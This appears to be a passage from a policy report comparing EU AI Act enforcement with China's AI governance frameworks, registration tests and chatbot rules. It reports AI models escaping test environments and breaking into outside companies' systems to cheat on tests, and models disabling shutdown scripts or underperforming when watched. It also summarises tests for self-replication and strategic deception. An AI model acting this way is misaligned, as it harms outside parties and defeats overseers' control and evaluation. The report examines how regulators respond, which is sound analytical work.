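Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, and order companies to reduce risks. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be:

€30 billion × 3% = €900 million

That is less than half the 7% maximum fine for a banned practice. Refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (European Commission, 2026), in force since 10 August, governs how the Commission chooses independent experts, gains access to a model and hears a company's defence before fining it.

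Few people are available to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different numbers: 38 people on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

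Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office, with so few people, should concentrate on the handful of companies that build the most capable models. That is easier for these models than for high-risk systems, where thousands of companies may sell products and 27 countries share supervision. The office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. A November open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

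The Future Society and CeSIA, which run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, helped write the letter, as did Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. This supports the proponents' reply better than anything in the Global Call, because the same people are campaigning for the enforcement of existing duties that have no red line attached. But the duties concern the same catastrophes as the Global Call, so the letter would not help the rejected job applicant.

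### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules because they had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions, Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. News reports have often grouped these companies with those questioned about incidents. A week after the interview, on 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the EU had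 demanded information from dozens of companies after a series of incidents, although most of the requests were not about the incidents.

Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen wanted to know how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. She did not name the developers at the time, and said the Commission had already been in close contact with others.

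These requests count as enforcement in the limited sense used here, because a regulator with legal powers has asked companies for documents and they have to answer. For the most powerful models in the EU, enforcement of the duties began before enforcement of the prohibitions, although critics had expected only the prohibitions to have force.

### Two escapes in July

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Stan reports that they did it to cheat on the test, and that one of them was Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time.

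On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission before going public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

Neither incident is known to have caused a catastrophe, and neither involved a prohibited practice. But in both, AI systems acted outside the limits their developers had set and attacked outsiders, which comes close to the dangers that red-line campaigners most want to prevent. Both incidents also happened before the Commission could fine anyone, which may matter if it tries to punish conduct from July.

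The Commission's tone hardened over the following months. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

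The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement, and whether people can still monitor new models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, a convener of the IDAIS meetings. The experts warned that leading developers had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

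By mid-October Virkkunen had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had to answer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The questions covered whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's summary, its questions included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

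On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not accused either company of breaking the law.

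### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The escapes happened during testing, so this exemption may decide both cases.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law never envisaged AI agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. The Act supports his reading because it defines putting a system into service as its first use for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its models to attack outsiders.

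An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower theory of enforcement than critics suggest. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

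That comparison also shows the weakness of the Commission's position. Laboratory safety rules apply before anything escapes, and inspectors can visit a laboratory that has never had an accident. If the AI Office can act only after a model has reached someone else's computers, it has no legal way to require better containment beforehand.

*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the escape counts as such testing because it involved Hugging Face's real systems. But the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an escape is not planned. A better argument comes from Article 55, which requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The word "development" would add little if the duty began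 only at release. Lawyers for the companies could reply that Article 55 applies only to models already in the Act's scope, and that it then requires their developers to look back at how they made them.

Sol may be the easiest case. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when it tested the model in July, it would find it hard to claim the exemption for work before release, even if that exemption covered the unreleased model beside it. The same would be true of Anthropic for any Claude model it had already released.

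This dispute shows a difference between the EU's rules and the red lines that scientists have proposed. The Act regulates products, so its duties mostly apply to models placed on the market. The Beijing lines set out what no AI system should be able to do, whether or not it is for sale, and the Oxford group wanted the most advanced developers to prove safety during training. A model that escapes before release can do as much damage as one that escapes afterwards, so a ban on behaviour that also applied before release would add protection that the EU's risk management layer may not provide.

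### What the possible outcomes would show

If the Commission fined either company for failing to assess the risks of its internal testing, and the EU's courts upheld the decision, the duties would have force even where the Act contains no ban. That would be the strongest evidence yet against the claim that only prohibitions matter. An order to contain and monitor models during testing might improve safety more than a fine. The Commission could instead accept binding commitments from the companies.

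A fine for incomplete or misleading answers would show that the AI Office can make companies answer its questions, which it needs to be able to do, but not that it can make them reduce a risk.

One would also need to check what the companies had changed without being told to. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had extended its automated monitoring, six days before the AI Office sent its first requests. The requests can't have prompted that change, though the prospect of the Office's new powers may have contributed.

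If the Commission gave up because the Act did not cover testing, the EU's duties would have a gap where loss of control is perhaps most likely to begin. Lawmakers could close it by amending the exemption, but the Digital Omnibus shows that they can also loosen other duties when they amend the Act.

If the Commission's requests led to no case for a long time, outsiders could not easily tell whether the law was too weak or the Commission was afraid to use it. The Commission has political reasons to hesitate. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, and the sixth month ends in early February 2027.

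American authorities are looking at the same companies under older, more general laws. According to Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. A law against breaking into computers does not depend on whether the model that broke in was on sale.

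## Bottom lines and risk grades in China's AI governance

In September 2026, TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published the third edition of the country's main guidance on AI risk. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to raise its test score, exploited a weakness in its environment, broke out and got into real systems outside. The escape is very similar to one OpenAI disclosed in July. EU officials are still working out whether their law covers an escape during testing. Chinese officials have described the danger more plainly, but in guidance that companies don't have to follow.

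### Three editions in three years

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. Sheehan and Singer report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that the 2025 edition drew on government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. One of the CAC's technical centres helped draft the 2026 edition, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

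TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorted risks into those that come from the technology and those that come from its use. The 2025 edition added a third category, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. The 2026 edition keeps all three:

- inherent risks, which come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment, such as biased results from hiring software
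- application risks, which come from use and misuse, such as an AI agent that exceeds its permissions or a robot that injures someone
- derivative risks to society, the environment and ethics, such as job losses and, at the extreme, AI escaping human control

At first, TC260's framework listed risks without ranking them, which DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasted with the EU AI Act's risk tiers. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, the first edition did propose that developers file a record of any system whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a threshold. This was close to what the IDAIS scientists had asked for in Beijing six months earlier.

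TC260 has treated loss of control more concretely each year. In 2024 it listed uncontrollable AI as a future ethical risk. In 2025 it made preventing loss of control a principle, and wrote that AI might one day copy itself and start "vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. By 2026 it was relaying reports that some models had altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a task, and that others had deliberately performed worse when they noticed that someone was testing them.

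The framework is guidance, but it may still influence regulators. In an interview for *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that officials can hold up against a company. He also expected companies that follow it to earn more trust from customers. His point carries some weight because companies selling in China have good reason to care what their regulator thinks, but he gave no case in which officials had used the framework this way.

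### Grading a chatbot and a self-copying model

TC260 grades a risk by the setting in which people use the AI, the AI's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The 2025 edition named five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 wants stronger measures for higher grades and expects each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme. Ten days after publishing that edition, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

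A system's grade can depend heavily on how a regulator combines the factors. Suppose an official scores each factor from 1 to 5, to match the five grades, starting with the hypothetical companion chatbot that fed its user's delusions. The setting might score 4, because some users are ill and rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Its intelligence might score 2, because it talks but can't act, and its million users might score 3. The official then grades a second system, a model that can copy itself but runs only inside a closed laboratory.

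| System | Setting | Intelligence | Scale | Grade by average | Grade by highest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0, considerable | 4, major |
| Self-copying model in a laboratory | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.7, considerable | 5, extremely serious |

The scores are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. If officials average the factors, both systems get the same grade, because the laboratory model's small scale offsets its danger. Grading by the highest factor separates the two systems but also grades some harmless systems too high. The highest factor is the better guide for the harms that red-line campaigners worry about, because a model that escapes doesn't stay at a small scale.

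Either way, the chatbot gets a grade, which it would not under the Venice scientists' proposal or OpenAI's framework. In principle, its developer should then take measures that suit that grade. This is close to the third view, in which a duty to reduce risk applies at every level, except that a company breaks no law by ignoring its grade.

### What officials mean by a bottom line

Chinese officials usually speak of a "bottom line" for safety rather than a red line, and they use the term more loosely than campaigners use "red line". In the 2026 edition, TC260 calls for strict adherence to the bottom line and for timely measures against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. These risks range from a leaked phone number to human extinction, and a timely measure could be a ban or a warning letter.

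Wang Yingchun of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory gave a shorter list in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to Jiang, he wrote that the 2025 framework guards the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Social stability is a much more familiar concern for Chinese regulators than human survival, and much of their AI law already aims to protect it.

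Some Chinese scholars treat the bottom line as still needing to be designed. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng Chunlu, 2025), written at the Central Party School, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI disaster and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and systems with enough redundancy to survive failures. TC260 is at a similar stage, writing that China should actively study common rules for catastrophic AI risks. It also calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority".

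Human control of AI has clear political backing in China. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Two months later TC260 repeated the list almost word for word, but it did not specify a capability that no model may have or a test that would show when a developer must stop.

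### What companies have to do

Since August 2023, China's binding Interim Measures on generative AI have banned services offered to the public from generating certain content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or material that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. These bans are red lines in the strict sense, because no benefit or safeguard makes the content lawful. Providers must also take steps against discrimination in training data and in their services.

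A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later.

The assessment is unusually specific. A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, and the rest include stolen trade secrets, invasions of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must test its service against these risks. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a sample of at least 300 questions that the service ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95%. It must also refuse no more than 5% of ordinary questions, so that companies can't pass by refusing everything.

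EU regulators have not set a minimum refusal rate like China's, and OpenAI chose its own standard when it released Astra with a refusal rate of 91.5%. That rate isn't directly comparable to the Chinese one, because OpenAI's testers tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, while the Chinese refusal test draws on the groups for socialist values and discrimination. But the Chinese test shows that a regulator can set a minimum in advance and make release depend on it.

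In a single sentence, the same document tells companies to be careful about long-term risks such as self-replication, deception and biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for them. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025, turned the basic safety requirements into a national standard. It is formally a recommended standard, though a company that wants its service registered has an obvious reason to meet it.

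Several other rules apply after launch or outside generative AI:

- **Labels.** Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with visible labels in many cases and with hidden data in the file. Platforms must check for them.
- **Cybersecurity.** The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that supports research and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives companies no specific new duty to make models safe. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations of the law to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.
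- **Children.** Binding rules on information that may harm minors took effect on 1 March 2026, and providers of generative AI may not push such information to them.
- **Automated decisions.** Under the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, an organisation must assess the impact before it uses personal data for automated decisions, and keep the decisions fair and transparent.

The last of these would help the rejected job applicant. An employer in China that uses software to sort CVs must already assess its effect on applicants, whereas the EU's duties for such software start in December 2027. The Chinese duty is narrower, because the assessment concerns personal information and the software's maker does not have to run the full set of bias tests that the EU will require.

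The rule on children is binding, but it can miss a harm named in the guidance. In 2025 TC260 warned that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to learn independently. The tutoring chatbot that slowly set children back in mathematics would be an example, but a ban on harmful information wouldn't cover it because the chatbot shows them nothing unsuitable. Guo Xiujing and Feng Hongrong (2026) complain in *迈向敏捷治理* that AI in schools lacks both standards and supervision.

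### Rules for chatbots that act like people

China has gone further than most countries in regulating companion chatbots. The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and final rules followed in 2026. Under the draft, providers could not design services to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce addiction. They would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, intervene when they found extreme distress or addiction, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user talked explicitly about suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation.

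The man whose chatbot turned him against his sister would have had more protection under this draft than in Texas, because the provider would have had to notice his growing dependence and distress, regardless of its intent. He talked to the chatbot for several hours a day, so the reminder would have appeared often, though he could have ignored it.

The draft required a security assessment when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Smaller services still had the basic duties. These duties fall below the threshold for prohibition, and they are among the few in any country that address harm that builds up over months of conversation.

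This protection is intrusive because a company has to analyse its users' most private conversations to detect dependence. The same draft also banned chatbots from generating content that endangers national security. A user who confides political doubts to a companion chatbot might reasonably worry about who else will learn of them.

### Whom regulators have punished

Chinese authorities have used their AI rules far more often than European ones have used the AI Act's bans. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, removing more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and punishing more than 3,700 accounts. The targets included apps that undress people in photographs, cloned voices and services that had never registered. In February 2026 the CAC reported action against 13,421 accounts and more than 543,000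 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content.

Individual cases show more clearly how the rules work. In 2024 officials in Chongqing ordered a company to suspend the writing tool on its AI writing website for 15 days because it had generated prohibited content. No one is known to have stopped a product under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app with about 116,000 users, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. One received four years and the other 18 months, and they appealed.

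Prosecutors in that case used ordinary criminal law and objected to the sexual content rather than to any dependence the app had created. Campaign totals also mix serious and trivial cases, since one unlabelled video counts as much as a fake doctor selling medicine. No public case appears to concern a model that deceived its testers, copied itself or helped with a pathogen.

Chinese officials have given such dangers some attention. Since December 2023, binding rules on research ethics have required expert review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings where people could get hurt. This requirement applies before a product exists. The Interim Measures do not cover research and development work on systems not offered to the public in China, so a model that escaped during testing would probably fall outside them, and EU regulators face much the same gap.

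### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The most detailed Chinese rules on extreme risks come from researchers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers misuse for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, accidents and harm to society. It follows the usual risk management cycle.

Red lines mark intolerable risks and yellow lines give early warning. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where its developer may release it routinely and keep monitoring it. If a model falls between the lines, its developer needs stronger safeguards and must limit who can use it. If it is above the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. To place a model, assessors consider where it will run, who might cause the harm and what the model can do. A model that can write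 working malware, for example, is less dangerous inside a sealed laboratory than on a public website.

The laboratory tested leading models from several countries and published the results the same month. None crossed a red line.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, and uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication, and strategic deception | Most models were green, but some reasoning models were yellow |
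| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models were yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out that most models were yellow |

The persuasion result is the most interesting for the dispute over red lines. Most of these models were already on sale, so by the laboratory's own standard their developers should have strengthened safeguards and restricted access, but the laboratory had no power to make them do so. The biological result has a different weakness, since "could not rule out" leaves a developer unsure whether the stricter duties have begun.

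The findings on cyberattacks are out of date. By August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and TC260 now reports that advanced models have carried out simulated multi-step attacks on their own. The laboratory's second round of tests, in February 2026, used harder cyberattack scenarios and examined how agents change as they add to their own memory and tools.

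Like the American companies' frameworks, the document is voluntary. The companies whose models it would restrict most did not help write it, so there was less reason to set the lines leniently, but those who wrote it cannot enforce them. The red zone is closer to a prohibition than OpenAI's thresholds are because the prescribed response is to suspend work, although even the laboratory is not bound to do so.

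### Administrative force, and where it is pointed

One reason for optimism is that Chinese officials turn guidance into rules quickly. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the American NIST framework, which is also voluntary, but expect China to produce binding standards from its own much faster. They note that standards on labelling had taken effect within a year of the first edition. The regulator already controls which chatbots may launch, and it can switch off a product within days. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes checks by the company, an outside tester and the regulator. If that system works, a risk grade could have more effect in practice than a European duty that nobody supervises.

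A more sceptical reading is that China strictly controls content and has a separate set of principles about extreme risk. Sheehan and Singer think political content has mainly driven the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The trigger for registration supports their view, since a specialised model that designs proteins, and might help someone design a toxin, could escape registration if the public never uses it.

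The sceptics also have evidence about testing. In the same broadcast, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) described AI safety defences as exploratory. Open models add to the difficulty, because a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. The 2025 framework responded with a stronger assessment of flaws that spread from open models, but Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying.

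The sceptical reading fits the current evidence better, except that China's binding duties reach well beyond politics. The rules on companion chatbots and automated decisions protect people from ordinary harms that red-line campaigns leave out. Under Wang Yingchun's definition of the bottom line, companies have enforceable duties to protect social stability and some to protect national security, but almost none to protect human survival.

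China enforces both its prohibitions on content and the duties beneath them by checking models for forbidden answers before and after launch. Critics of red lines had expected the prohibitions to be enforced and the duties to weaken. For extreme risks, China has no binding prohibition written for AI and few binding duties, though general laws on biosecurity and computer crime still apply to people who misuse a model.

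China could narrow that gap without a new law. The CAC could add questions about pathogens and cyberattacks, with a minimum refusal rate, to the assessment that companies already take before launch. It could also extend registration to models above a computing threshold, as TC260 suggested in 2024. A model that passed by filtering its answers could still be capable of helping an attacker, and the test would come too late for a model that escaped while still in the laboratory. But the CAC would be the first regulator to set a pass mark for one of the dangers on the Beijing scientists' list.
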